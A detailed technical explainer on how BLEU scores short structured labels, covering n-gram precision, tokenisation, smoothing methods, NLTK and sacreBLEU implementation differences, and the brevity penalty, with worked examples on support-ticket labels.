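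Many extracted values are shorter than four words and so have no 4-grams. *AgenticIE* (2025), which describes a system for extracting information from regulatory documents, still scores extracted values with BLEU on n-grams up to length 4. It recommends BLEU for fields whose wording can vary, such as a product's intended use, and stresses exact match for declaration numbers and product codes, where one wrong character makes the value unusable. That division is sensible, but the 4-gram count is meaningless even for an intended use if it has fewer than four tokens.

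Programs also differ in how they count a text too short to contain an n-gram of a given length. In the original formula, a two-word prediction adds nothing to the 3-gram and 4-gram totals. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, is part of a widely used Python toolkit for language processing. It sets the number of n-grams to at least 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so a two-word prediction counts as one unmatched 3-gram and one unmatched 4-gram.

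Suppose a test set has 50 four-word labels and 50 two-word labels, and a model gets all 100 exactly right. The original formula gives a pooled 4-gram precision of 50/50. The toolkit's code gives a lower 4-gram precision of 50/100, and a 3-gram precision of 100/150, because some of the correct answers are short.

### Omissions, meaning and word order

Precision divides by the length of the prediction, so it does not penalize omissions. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the two-word translation "of the", which gets 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on 2-grams against their "guide to action" references. For the billing ticket, "category billing" also gets 2/2 and 1/1, although the priority is missing. Even the answer "priority", which gives no value for either field, gets 1/1 on single words. BLEU therefore adds a separate penalty for short output.

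Clipped n-gram precision also gives every word the same weight. The answer "type billing priority high" has both values right and only renames the first field. It gets 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0/1, the same as "category billing priority low", which would send an urgent ticket to the back of the queue. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn raise the same objection about translation in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*. Dropping a word that carries the content lowers the score no more than dropping a word like "the". They add that words without a match are interchangeable, and in one of their examples, replacing the unmatched words "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" leaves the score unchanged. On the ticket, "low", "urgent" and "purple" all get the same score as the priority, even though "urgent" may be what the company means by "high".

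A small change of wording can therefore reverse the meaning while lowering the score only a little. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) raises this problem for scoring model-written comments on code. In the example from the discussion of edit similarity, the reference is "The device is safe to use". The prediction "The device is not safe to use" matches it on six of seven words and four of six 2-grams. "You may safely use the device" has the right meaning but matches on only three of six words and one of five 2-grams.

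N-grams do record some word order, since a 2-gram matches only if its two words are neighbours. But they don't record where in the text a match occurs. Lin and Och (2004), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*, take the reference "police killed the gunman" and compare two translations:

- "police kill the gunman"
- "the gunman kill police"

Both translations match the reference on "police", "the" and "gunman", and on the 2-gram "the gunman". Both therefore have a 1-gram precision of 3/4 and a 2-gram precision of 1/3, although one of them reverses who killed whom. Lin and Och counted only single words and 2-grams, but longer n-grams would not distinguish the translations, because neither has a matching 3-gram.

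The alternative finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "Police kill the gunman" shares three words in order ("police", "the", "gunman") and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only two and scores 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that reverses the meaning.

Callison-Burch and colleagues work out how many orderings of a translation can share a score. They cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching 2-gram. Shuffling the pieces can't reduce the number of matches. A translation with k tokens and b matching 2-grams has k − b pieces, which can be ordered in (k − b)! ways. Their example has 18 tokens and ten matching 2-grams, so it has eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 orders, nearly all of them gibberish. They acknowledge that these variants are artificial, and real systems don't shuffle their output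 at random.

Short labels leave less room for reordering a prediction without lowering its score. The prediction "category refund priority high" has one matching 2-gram, "priority high". Keeping that pair together leaves three pieces, which can be arranged in six orders, including "refund priority high category". Swapped values are a more realistic error. The prediction "category high priority billing" has both fields wrong but scores 4/4 on single words. Only its 2-gram precision, 0/3, reflects the error.

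### Tokenisation

All these counts depend on how the program splits text into tokens. Earlier, the answer "category: billing; priority: high" got a single-word precision of 0.25, 0.57 or 1 depending on how the program handled punctuation. Punctuation affects longer n-grams even more. If the program treats each colon and semicolon as a separate token, none of the six 2-grams match, because a punctuation mark stands between every pair of words. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), which examines how researchers score machine-written comments on program code, gives an example in which one tokenisation leaves a single matching 2-gram and no matching 3-grams or 4-grams.

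A common default is the "13a" tokeniser, named after a scoring script for translation contests. The code of Hugging Face's *tokenizer 13a*, which the company copied from the scoring tool sacreBLEU, shows its rules:

- Underscores, colons, slashes, double quotes, brackets and braces always become separate tokens.
- Full stops and commas do too, unless they stand between two digits.
- A hyphen becomes a separate token only after a digit, so "24-hour" is three tokens and "same-day" is one.
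- Capital letters stay as they are.

The digit rule works well for decimals. It keeps "1.2" whole, so "1.2" scores 0 against "12", compared with 0.67 for edit similarity. The other rules have strange effects on category names. The table shows the single-word precision of four answers when the reference label is "billing_error".

| Prediction | Right category? | Split at spaces | 13a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
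| billing error | yes | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| billing-error | yes | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Billing_error | yes | 0/1 | 2/3 |
| billing_dispute | no | 0/1 | 2/3 |

With 13a tokenization, the wrong category "billing_dispute" scores two thirds because "billing" and the underscore both match. A correct answer with a capital letter also scores two thirds, and a correct answer with a hyphen instead of the underscore scores zero.

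JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, makes this problem worse. 13a splits the JSON billing label, {"category": "billing", "priority": "high"}, into 17 tokens, 13 of them punctuation. An answer in the same format with both values wrong still scores 15/17, or 0.88, on single words, while the plain-text version of that answer scores 2/4. If a model uses single quotes instead of double quotes, 13a leaves the quotes attached to the words. An answer with both values right then has nine tokens and scores 5/9, because only the braces, colons and comma match.

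A grader can avoid this by parsing the JSON before comparing anything. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) does so, and one of its scores then compares the words in each value after lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles, so quotes and braces get no credit.

The toolkit code by Lee and colleagues takes lists of tokens and does not tokenise text itself. Python treats a string as a sequence of characters, so a programmer who forgets to split the text gets character n-grams and no error message. The 1-gram precision of "Category billing priority low" is then 26/29, or 0.90, instead of 3/4.

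Capital letters also affect scores in ordinary text. *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks* (2025), a study of machine-read historical records, notes that BLEU is more sensitive to capitals, symbols and accents than a character-based error rate. One wrong capital changes a single character, but it stops the whole word and every n-gram containing it from matching.

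#### How far tokenisation moves BLEU

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much text processing changes the BLEU scores of translations. Post took one system's output from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation, covering translation between English and six other languages in both directions, and scored it several times, changing only how the output and references were processed. Papers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and report it in points. Three common processing methods gave scores that differed by about 1 point on average, and by 1.8 points for German to English (31.2 to 33.0). Ignoring capitalization added another 1.2 or 1.3 points for that pair. Post notes that these differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

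Post also simulated a mistake that is easy to make. Older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a careless researcher might do the same to the references. Different rare words then match each other, which raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, found larger effects in the 2020 contest. Splitting the text more aggressively and standardising its punctuation raised one Japanese-to-English system's score from 25.5 to 27.8 and one Chinese-to-English system's from 36.6 to 39.5. The best two Japanese-to-English systems were only 1.1 points apart, so their order could easily reverse if the two teams scored their own output with different tokenisers. A score based on short runs of characters rose only from 0.536 to 0.541 for the Japanese-to-English system.

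Marie and colleagues surveyed 769 translation papers and found that nearly 40 percent of those from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers. Such comparisons can mislead if the scores were computed differently.

Post's remedy was to take the choice away from researchers. sacreBLEU, the tool Post released, takes ordinary untokenised text, applies its own tokeniser to both the output and the references, and prints a line of settings called a signature. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports a typical one:

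nrefs:1 case:mixed eff:no tok:13a smooth:exp version:2.5.1

The signature records that each sentence has one reference, that capitals are kept, and that the score was computed with the 13a tokeniser and version 2.5.1 of the software. The "eff" and "smooth" entries record how the software handles n-gram lengths with no matches. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if their signatures are identical.

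Many researchers still leave such details out. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that papers at one conference named the software behind only 34.2 percent of the metrics they used, and papers at another named it for only 42.6 percent. Marie and colleagues also found papers that compared sacreBLEU scores with those from other tools.

A sacreBLEU signature records which tokeniser a researcher used, but that tokeniser may not suit the text. The sacreBLEU documentation shows a Japanese test set that scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with a tokeniser made for Japanese, which does not put spaces between words. The signature also does not record changes a researcher made to the text before scoring. If one team removes the braces and quotes from its JSON labels and another leaves them in, both will report "tok:13a", but their scores will not be comparable.

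## Combining n-gram orders: zero counts and smoothing in sentence BLEU

Clipped counting produces four precisions, one each for single words, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Researchers call the length n the *order* of an n-gram. BLEU combines the four orders by multiplying their precisions and taking the fourth root, which gives the geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the prediction is at least as long as the reference.

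The 18-word translation about the guide to action has precisions of 17/18, 10/17, 7/16 and 4/15 against its three references. Their product is 0.065, and its fourth root, 0.50, is the BLEU score.

Papineni and colleagues chose the geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer, from 0.94 to 0.27 in this example. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling any one of the four precisions multiplies the score by 1.19. One more matching 4-gram would raise this translation's score by 0.029, while one more matching word would raise it by 0.007. With an arithmetic mean, the two gains would be nearly equal, at 0.017 and 0.014.

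### When one precision is zero

If any of the four precisions is 0, the product is 0 and so is the score. The bad 14-word translation of the same sentence has no matching 3-gram, so it scores 0, the same as a translation with no correct words.

In a footnote, the IBM researchers call the geometric average harsh when a precision is zero, but they expect that to be "extremely rare in test corpora of reasonable size". They had corpus BLEU in mind, whose pooled counts also avoid the zero for labels. Suppose 100 tickets all have the label "category billing priority high", and a model gets 60 exactly right and writes "low" for "high" on the other 40. The pooled precisions are 360/400, 260/300, 160/200 and 60/100, and corpus BLEU is 0.78.

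Sentence BLEU scores each ticket separately, and zeros are common because one wrong word in a four-word label makes p_4 zero. The 40 wrong answers each score 0, so the average over the 100 tickets is 0.60, the same as the exact-match rate. A longer prediction scores above 0 only if it contains the complete label word for word. Ignoring case, "Category billing priority high today" would score 0.67, while "the category is billing and the priority is high" would score 0.

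### Rules for filling in the zeros

*Smoothing* replaces the zero with a small positive number so that the other three precisions still count. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of doing this. The precision for order n is p_n = m_n / l_n, where m_n is the number of matching n-grams and l_n is the number of n-grams in the prediction. For "category billing priority low", the matches for n = 1 to 4 are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the totals are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first three precisions multiply to 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the fourth is 0/1.

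**Method 1** replaces a match count of 0 with a small constant ε. With ε = 0.1, the fourth precision becomes 0.1/1 = 0.1. The product of the four precisions is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and its fourth root is 0.40.

**Method 2** adds 1 to the matches and to the total for every order above 1, whether or not the count is zero:

p_n = (m_n + 1) / (l_n + 1) for n = 2, 3, 4

The precisions become 3/4, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.1875 and the score is 0.66.

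**Method 3** comes from NIST's official scoring script. It replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on. The ticket has only one zero count, so the fourth precision is (1/2)/1 = 0.5. The product is 0.125 and the score is 0.59.

**Method 4** is Chen and Cherry's own variation on method 3. They worried that a short prediction gets too much credit from a fixed count of 1/2, because that count is divided by a small total. A four-word prediction has one 4-gram, so it gets a 4-gram precision of 0.5, while a 20-word prediction has 17 and gets 0.03. In their version the k-th zero count becomes

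(ln T / K)^k

where T is the number of tokens in the prediction and K is a constant, set to 5. For four tokens, ln 4 / 5 = 0.277, the product is 0.25 × 0.277 = 0.069, and the score is 0.51. The first filled-in count stays below method 3's value of 1/2 for predictions of up to 12 tokens and exceeds it for longer ones.

The four methods therefore give the same wrong answer scores from 0.40 to 0.66. The constants matter as much as the choice of method, since method 1 with ε = 0.01 gives 0.22.

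| Prediction | Fields right | Unsmoothed | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| category billing priority high | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| category billing priority low | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| category refund priority high | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| category refund priority low | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
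| the category is billing and the priority is high | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Smoothing separates the three wrong labels, which all score 0 without it. But every smoothing method also ranks the correct full sentence last, below the answer with both fields wrong. The sentence has no matching 2-gram, and dividing the filled-in counts by its larger totals (eight 2-grams, seven 3-grams and six 4-grams) gives lower precisions. A wrong priority and a wrong category get different smoothed scores because the errors are in different positions, as with the separate precisions.

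The remaining methods use neighbouring orders to estimate the missing count. Method 5 replaces each count with the average of the smoothed count one order below, the original count, and the original count one order above. It sets the count for order 0 to m_1 + 1. For the wrong priority, it gives counts of 3, 2, 1 and 1/3, and a score of 0.54. Method 6 estimates 3-gram and 4-gram precision by assuming that precision keeps falling by the same ratio from one order to the next, then combines each estimate with the observed precision. Method 7 applies method 4 and then method 5.

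### What smoothing gained on translations

Chen and Cherry tested the methods on data from the annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, where human judges compare different systems' translations of the same sentence. They chose the constants (ε = 0.1, K = 5, and a weight of 5 for method 6) using the 2008 into-English data, then tested on the 2012 and 2013 data, which covered translation between English and French, Spanish, German, Czech and Russian. The into-English test sets had 34,909 and 281,666 pairs of translations, and the out-of-English sets had 47,875 and 220,808.

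For each pair, they checked whether sentence BLEU preferred the same translation as the human judge. They left out pairs the judge had rated equal, and counted BLEU ties as half an agreement and half a disagreement. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random choices.

| Method | Tau, into English | Tau, out of English |
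| --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
| 6 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| 7 | 0.236 | 0.187 |

A tau of 0.165 means that BLEU agreed with the judge on about 58 percent of pairs, and 0.236 means about 62 percent. For translation into English, 0.059 of the 0.071 improvement in tau comes from using any smoothing at all. This is probably because unsmoothed BLEU scores both translations 0 in many pairs, and a tie adds nothing to tau. Even with the best smoothing method, sentence BLEU disagrees with the judge on well over a third of pairs.

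The choice of smoothing method made almost no difference when Chen and Cherry ranked whole systems by their average sentence scores, weighted by reference length. For translation into English, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.887 with every method and also without smoothing. They explain that all the methods give relatively low scores to the sentences that need smoothing, so those sentences hardly affect the average.

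This explanation fails for labels. The wrong priority scores 0.66 under method 2, which is not low, and on four-word labels every wrong answer needs smoothing. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 tickets exactly right and both fields wrong on the other 40. Model B gets 35 exactly right and only the priority wrong on the other 65. Under method 1, A averages 0.64 and B 0.61. Under method 2, A averages 0.75 and B 0.78. The smoothing method alone decides which model looks better. (B has more fields right, 135 of 200 against 120.)

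The constants have a similar weakness. Chen and Cherry tuned them on news sentences, not four-word labels, and software packages have adopted their values, including 0.1, as defaults.

### The score that add-one smoothing gives a wrong answer

Method 2 comes from Lin and Och's *ORANGE*, where they added 1 to the counts only for orders above 1. They did this so that a short translation can still get a positive score from its shorter n-grams and a translation with no matching word gets 0.

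The exception for single words is easy to overlook when writing a scorer by hand. If a programmer adds 1 at all four orders, a prediction with no matches has a precision of 1 / (l_n + 1) at each order. Here l_n is T − n + 1 for a prediction of T tokens. For three or more tokens, the score of a completely wrong prediction as long as its reference is therefore

1 / [(T + 1) × T × (T − 1) × (T − 2)]^(1/4)

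Predictions shorter than four words have no n-grams at some orders, and add-one smoothing gives each of those orders a precision of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. A one-word prediction that doesn't match the reference has precisions of 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.84. A two-word prediction with no matching words has precisions of 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.64.

| Tokens in prediction and reference | Product of the four precisions | Score of a completely wrong prediction |
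| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1/24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1/120 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1/7,920 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1/143,640 | 0.05 |

For 20-word sentences the floor is too low to matter, so this kind of scorer can look fine in a translation project. For one-word labels the floor is high enough to make the score almost useless. If the labels are "yes" and "no", a model that is always wrong averages 0.84, one that is right half the time averages 0.92, and one that is right 90 percent of the time averages 0.98.

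Lin and Och's version returns 0 when no words match, but a single matching word raises the score a lot. A four-word answer that shares only the word "category" with the billing label has precisions of 1/4, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 and scores 0.32. A model that follows the format always gets two words right, so its lowest possible score is the 0.38 in the earlier table.

Methods 1 and 3, as Chen and Cherry define them, also replace a zero count at order 1, so a completely wrong four-word label would score 0.05 under method 1 and 0.08 under method 3. The two most common packages avoid this by returning 0 when no word matches, although sacreBLEU has done so only since version 2.0.0.

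### Labels shorter than four tokens

If the reference label is "billing" and the model writes "billing", the single-word precision is 1/1. The prediction contains no 2-grams, 3-grams or 4-grams, so the other three precisions are 0/0, which is undefined, and BLEU needs a rule for handling them. A program can count the missing orders as zero, which gives this exact match a score of 0. It can smooth them, which gives a score that depends on the smoothing method. Or it can leave them out and average over the rest, which gives 1.

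NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit, which includes the BLEU code by Lee and colleagues) and sacreBLEU differ in these choices, and the behaviour of both depends on their settings. The table shows the scores each returns for a perfect match of one to four tokens, with sacreBLEU's scores divided by 100.

| Program and setting | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
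| NLTK, default (no smoothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NLTK, reweighting on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NLTK, method 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
| NLTK, method 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1 |
| NLTK, method 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1 |
| NLTK, method 4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 1 |
| sacreBLEU, default (method 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sacreBLEU, effective order on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sacreBLEU, method 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

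#### NLTK

By default, NLTK weights the four n-gram orders equally and does not smooth. When an order has no matches, NLTK replaces its zero precision with the smallest normal positive floating-point number, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For a one-word match, the resulting score is about 1.8 × 10^−231, which is effectively zero. NLTK also prints a warning to use a lower n-gram order or smoothing.

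NLTK's developers expect this result. *Tests for BLEU translation evaluation metric* checks that "John loves Mary" scores 0 against itself with four equal weights, and 1 when the weights cover only single words, or single words and 2-grams. Another test checks that "let go it" scores 0 against "let it go", so by default a scrambled three-word answer gets the same score as a perfect one.

Smoothing doesn't fix this, because NLTK treats the missing orders as failed matches. Under method 3, a perfect two-word label scores 0.59, the same as the four-word billing label with the wrong priority. The `auto_reweigh` setting fixes it for sentence BLEU by dividing the weight equally among the orders that the prediction contains. However, NLTK applies the setting only if the predictions total fewer than four tokens, so it has no effect on corpus BLEU for a realistic test set.

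Method 4 in NLTK gives 1 for one token and 0.22 for two. The formula uses the logarithm of the prediction's length T, which is 0 for a single token, so the code skips the smoothing and ignores the missing orders. For longer predictions, it replaces zero match counts with ln T / (2^k × K) instead of Chen and Cherry's (ln T / K)^k. For "category billing priority low", the code gives 0.43, while the published formula gives 0.51. The score of 4.43 out of 100 for the output "It is ." in NLTK's *Sample usage for bleu* matches the code's formula.

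NLTK's method 5 also departs from the paper. Chen and Cherry average the match counts of neighbouring orders, but NLTK averages the precisions, so a perfect match of five or more words scores 1.12, above BLEU's maximum of 1. Method 7 did best in Chen and Cherry's experiment, but it is a poor choice in NLTK because it includes method 5 and has the same fault.

#### sacreBLEU

SacreBLEU's *bleu.py* uses smoothing method 3 by default. It calls method 1 `floor`, method 2 `add-k` and method 3 `exp`. Method 3 doesn't help with a one-word label, because the code stops at the first order for which the prediction has no n-grams, before smoothing, and leaves the remaining precisions at 0. Method 2 works because the code adds 1 to both counts before it checks whether there are any n-grams, which turns 0/0 into 1/1.

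With `effective_order` on, the program averages only the n-gram orders that it reached. The setting is off by default. According to a comment in the code, systems get no credit for sentences shorter than four tokens without it. The program logs a warning when someone scores a single sentence with the setting off.

With the setting on, the code leaves out only the orders for which the prediction has no n-grams, although the documentation says it leaves out orders "for which precision is 0". "Category billing priority low" has one 4-gram, which doesn't match, so that order still counts and the score is 59 out of 100 with the setting on or off.

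With effective order on and the default smoothing, partly correct short labels also get reasonable scores. "Billing low" against "billing high" has a single-word precision of 1/2 and a smoothed 2-gram precision of 1/2, so it scores 50. Method 2 gives it 71 because it counts the missing 3-gram and 4-gram precisions as 1. NLTK with reweighting and no smoothing gives it 0.

A whole test set of short labels has the same problem. If a model correctly predicts 100 one-word labels, sacreBLEU's default corpus score is 0, because there are no 2-grams to pool. Adding one four-word label that the model also gets right raises the score to 100, because every order now has n-grams and all of them match. For the same 101 correct answers, NLTK's pooled precisions are 104/104, 3/103, 2/102 and 1/101, and it returns 0.05 on a 0–1 scale.

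#### Wrappers and older versions

Many people call these programs through another package, which may have its own defaults. Hugging Face's sacreBLEU wrapper leaves effective order off, although its documentation recommends turning it on for sentence scores. mbrs, a Python library for choosing the best of several model outputs, turns it on. A perfect one-word answer therefore scores 0 with the Hugging Face wrapper and 100 with mbrs. SacreBLEU also has a shortcut function, `sentence_bleu()`, with its own effective-order setting, so it helps to check which function a script calls.

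Older versions of NLTK skipped any order with no matches but kept the weights of the others at one quarter. Skipping a zero this way has the same effect as giving that order a precision of 1, a perfect match. On the tickets, a wrong priority would score 0.71, and an answer with both fields wrong would score 0.84 because it has more zeros to skip. In *A weird edge case for bleu scoring*, a thread on NLTK's issue tracker, users complained that a worse match could get a higher score, and the developers changed the code. A user of version 3.2 had reported that a perfect match of three tokens scored 0, while the same three tokens with the last one wrong scored 0.76.

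Method 4 also crashed on one-word predictions in version 3.2.5 because the code divided by the logarithm of 1, which is zero, as users describe in NLTK's *ZeroDivisionError when computing bleu_score*. In version 3.5, according to another bug report, it could assign a precision of more than 500 percent to predictions shorter than four tokens.

SacreBLEU's changes were smaller but still affect comparisons. Version 1.5.0 switched `sentence_bleu()` to method 3 and raised the default constant for method 1 from 0 to 0.1. Method 1 does no smoothing when the constant is 0, so with the default constant, the prediction with the wrong priority scored 0 before the change and 40 after it.

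### Choosing and reporting the settings

For labels of fewer than four tokens, lowering the maximum order is a simple alternative to smoothing. In NLTK, the maximum order is set by a list of weights, such as one half each for single words and 2-grams, and in sacreBLEU by `max_ngram_order`. If the shortest label has two tokens, a maximum of 2 removes the 0/0 problem for any prediction of at least two tokens.

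Lin and Och's experiment suggests that this loses little. They had a system produce 1,024 candidate translations of each of 872 Chinese sentences and checked how high smoothed BLEU ranked the human translations among them. The average rank was 363 with single words only, 261 with 2-grams added, and 237 with all four orders. So the 2-grams brought most of the improvement even on full sentences, where longer n-grams can help most.

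For sentence BLEU with four n-gram orders, sacreBLEU with method 3 and effective order on is the safest of the common choices. It gives full marks to a prediction that matches the label exactly, whatever its length, and 0 to one with no matching words. It still gives a low score to a correct answer written as a full sentence, and the score still depends on field order.

SacreBLEU prints a signature with each score for researchers to publish. The "eff" entry shows whether effective order was on, and the "smooth" entry names the smoothing method and any constant, as in "floor[0.10]". The signature does not record the maximum n-gram order, or whether the researcher averaged sentence scores or pooled the counts, so a paper has to state both. On the 100 tickets with 40 wrong priorities, averaging sentence scores with the default smoothing gives 0.84, and pooling the counts gives 0.78. NLTK prints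 no signature, so its users need to report the version, the weights, the smoothing method and any constant, whether they turned on `auto_reweigh`, and how they split the text into tokens.

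## The brevity penalty and the effect of output length

Precision alone does not penalise omissions, so the two-word translation "of the" has perfect precision against the "guide to action" references. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty (BP).

### The formula

Let c be the number of tokens in the prediction and r the number in the reference. Then:

- BP = 1 if c > r
- BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

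The complete formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(w_1 ln p_1 + w_2 ln p_2 + … + w_N ln p_N)

where the weights w_n add up to 1. Papineni and colleagues use N = 4 and give every order a weight of 1/4, which makes the second factor the fourth root of the product of the precisions. When the two lengths are equal, the exponent in BP is 0 and BP is 1. For "of the", the closest reference has 16 words, so BP is e^(1 − 16/2) = e^(−7), or about 0.0009.

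The IBM researchers rejected recall because, with several references, it favours output that combines their synonyms, such as "I always invariably perpetually do". They considered grouping synonyms across the references and computing recall over concepts, but thought this would be complicated because references differ in length, word order and syntax. The brevity penalty compares lengths instead. They added no penalty for long output because extra words already lower the precisions. For example, only two of the four 2-grams in "I always invariably perpetually do" match the references.

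The brevity penalty (BP) depends only on the lengths of the prediction and the reference, regardless of which words are missing. For the ticket label "category billing priority high", the answers "category billing" and "billing high" both get a BP of 0.37, although only "billing high" gives both the category and the priority.

### What one missing word costs

A prediction one token shorter than a 20-token reference has a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 20/19) = 0.95, so it loses 5 percent of its score. With a 4-token reference, the penalty is e^(1 − 4/3) = 0.72, a loss of 28 percent. With a 2-token reference, it is e^(1 − 2/1) = 0.37, a loss of 63 percent.

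Papineni and colleagues warned that computing the brevity penalty for each sentence and averaging the results would harshly penalize length differences in short sentences. Corpus BLEU therefore computes the penalty from the total length of all predictions, c, and the total length of all references, r, which leaves individual sentences some freedom to vary in length.

Pooling lets long predictions offset short ones. For example, a model might answer 50 billing tickets with the single word "billing" and another 50 with the nine-word sentence "the category is billing and the priority is high". If each reference has four tokens, the predictions total 500 tokens and the references 400, so corpus BLEU applies no brevity penalty. Scored individually, each one-word answer would have a BP of e^(1 − 4/1) ≈ 0.05.

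### Several references

With several references, BLEU uses the reference length closest to the prediction's length, which Papineni and colleagues call the "best match length". If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word prediction gets no penalty. For corpus BLEU, r is the sum of these best match lengths.

Using the closest reference length can make the brevity penalty (BP) jump. If the references have 2 and 13 tokens, a 7-token prediction is closer to the short one and gets a BP of 1. An 8-token prediction is closer to the long one and gets 0.54.

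When two references are equally close in length to the output, the NLTK code by Lee and colleagues uses the shorter one. This matters when a label has accepted synonyms. Suppose a grader accepts both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", and a model answers "blood pressure". The answer has two tokens and the references have one and three, so the code picks the one-token reference and applies no penalty. Both words and the 2-gram match the other reference, so with reweighting on, the answer scores 1 even though it omits "high".

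### Other penalties in print

Some papers print a different penalty. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) give it as the length ratio, min(1, c/r), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, which tests how well language models answer questions about Canada's national building code. They also state that they computed BLEU with NLTK's `sentence_bleu`, which uses the exponential penalty, so their scores probably follow the original formula, not the printed one. Reimplementing the printed formula would give higher scores to answers shorter than the reference.

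NIST changed the brevity penalty when it built its own score on IBM's BLEU. Doddington explains in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that the aim was to reduce the effect of small variations in length while still preventing people from gaming the score. When a prediction's length c is less than the average reference length r, the penalty is exp(β × (ln(c/r))²). The constant β is set to about −4.22 so that the penalty is 0.5 when c is two thirds of r.

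| Reference tokens | Prediction tokens | BLEU penalty | Length ratio | NIST penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |

The length ratio and BLEU's exponential penalty are nearly equal when one word in 20 is missing, but for a one-word answer to a four-word label the ratio is five times as large. NIST's penalty is milder than BLEU's when one word is missing from a long sentence, but harsher when one is missing from a short label, because that word is a larger share of the text.

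### Short answers and long answers

BLEU lowers the score of short predictions through the brevity penalty and of long ones only through precision, and the score falls faster as predictions get shorter than as they get longer. A prediction that is 1/k the length of the reference but otherwise perfect scores e^(1 − k). One that is k times the length of the reference, and contains all of it plus unrelated words, scores roughly 1/k if the reference is long. The score is 0.37 at half the reference length and about 0.5 at twice the length. It is 0.0001 at a tenth of the length and about 0.1 at ten times the length.

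Outputs that are slightly too short or slightly too long get nearly the same BLEU score. Dropping the last word of a 20-token reference gives 0.949, and so does adding one wrong word at the end. On the four-token billing label, dropping the last word gives 0.72 and adding a wrong one gives 0.67.

The next table gives sacreBLEU scores for answers to the billing ticket, with default smoothing and effective order on. The precision part is the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions before the brevity penalty.

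| Prediction | Tokens | BP | Precision part | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| category billing priority | 3 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| category billing priority low | 4 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| category billing | 2 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| billing high | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| the category is billing and the priority is high | 9 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| billing | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Only "billing high" and the full sentence get both values right, and they score below three answers that don't. An answer that leaves out the priority also scores higher than one that gets it wrong, which may be what a company wants, since a person can fill in a blank.

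#### One-word labels

If the reference is the single word "billing", the brevity penalty (BP) cannot lower the score of a prediction that contains any text, because only an empty prediction is shorter than the reference. For an empty prediction, the formula would divide by zero, so NLTK sets BP to 0.

Length therefore affects the score only when the output is longer than the reference. After lowercasing and removing the full stop, "The category is billing." has four tokens, one of which matches. BLEU with single words only gives 0.25. With n-grams of one to four words and sacreBLEU's default smoothing, the precisions are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and 1/8, and the score falls to 0.16, or to 0.11 if the program keeps the full stop as a fifth token. Edit similarity also penalizes the extra text, giving this answer 0.29.

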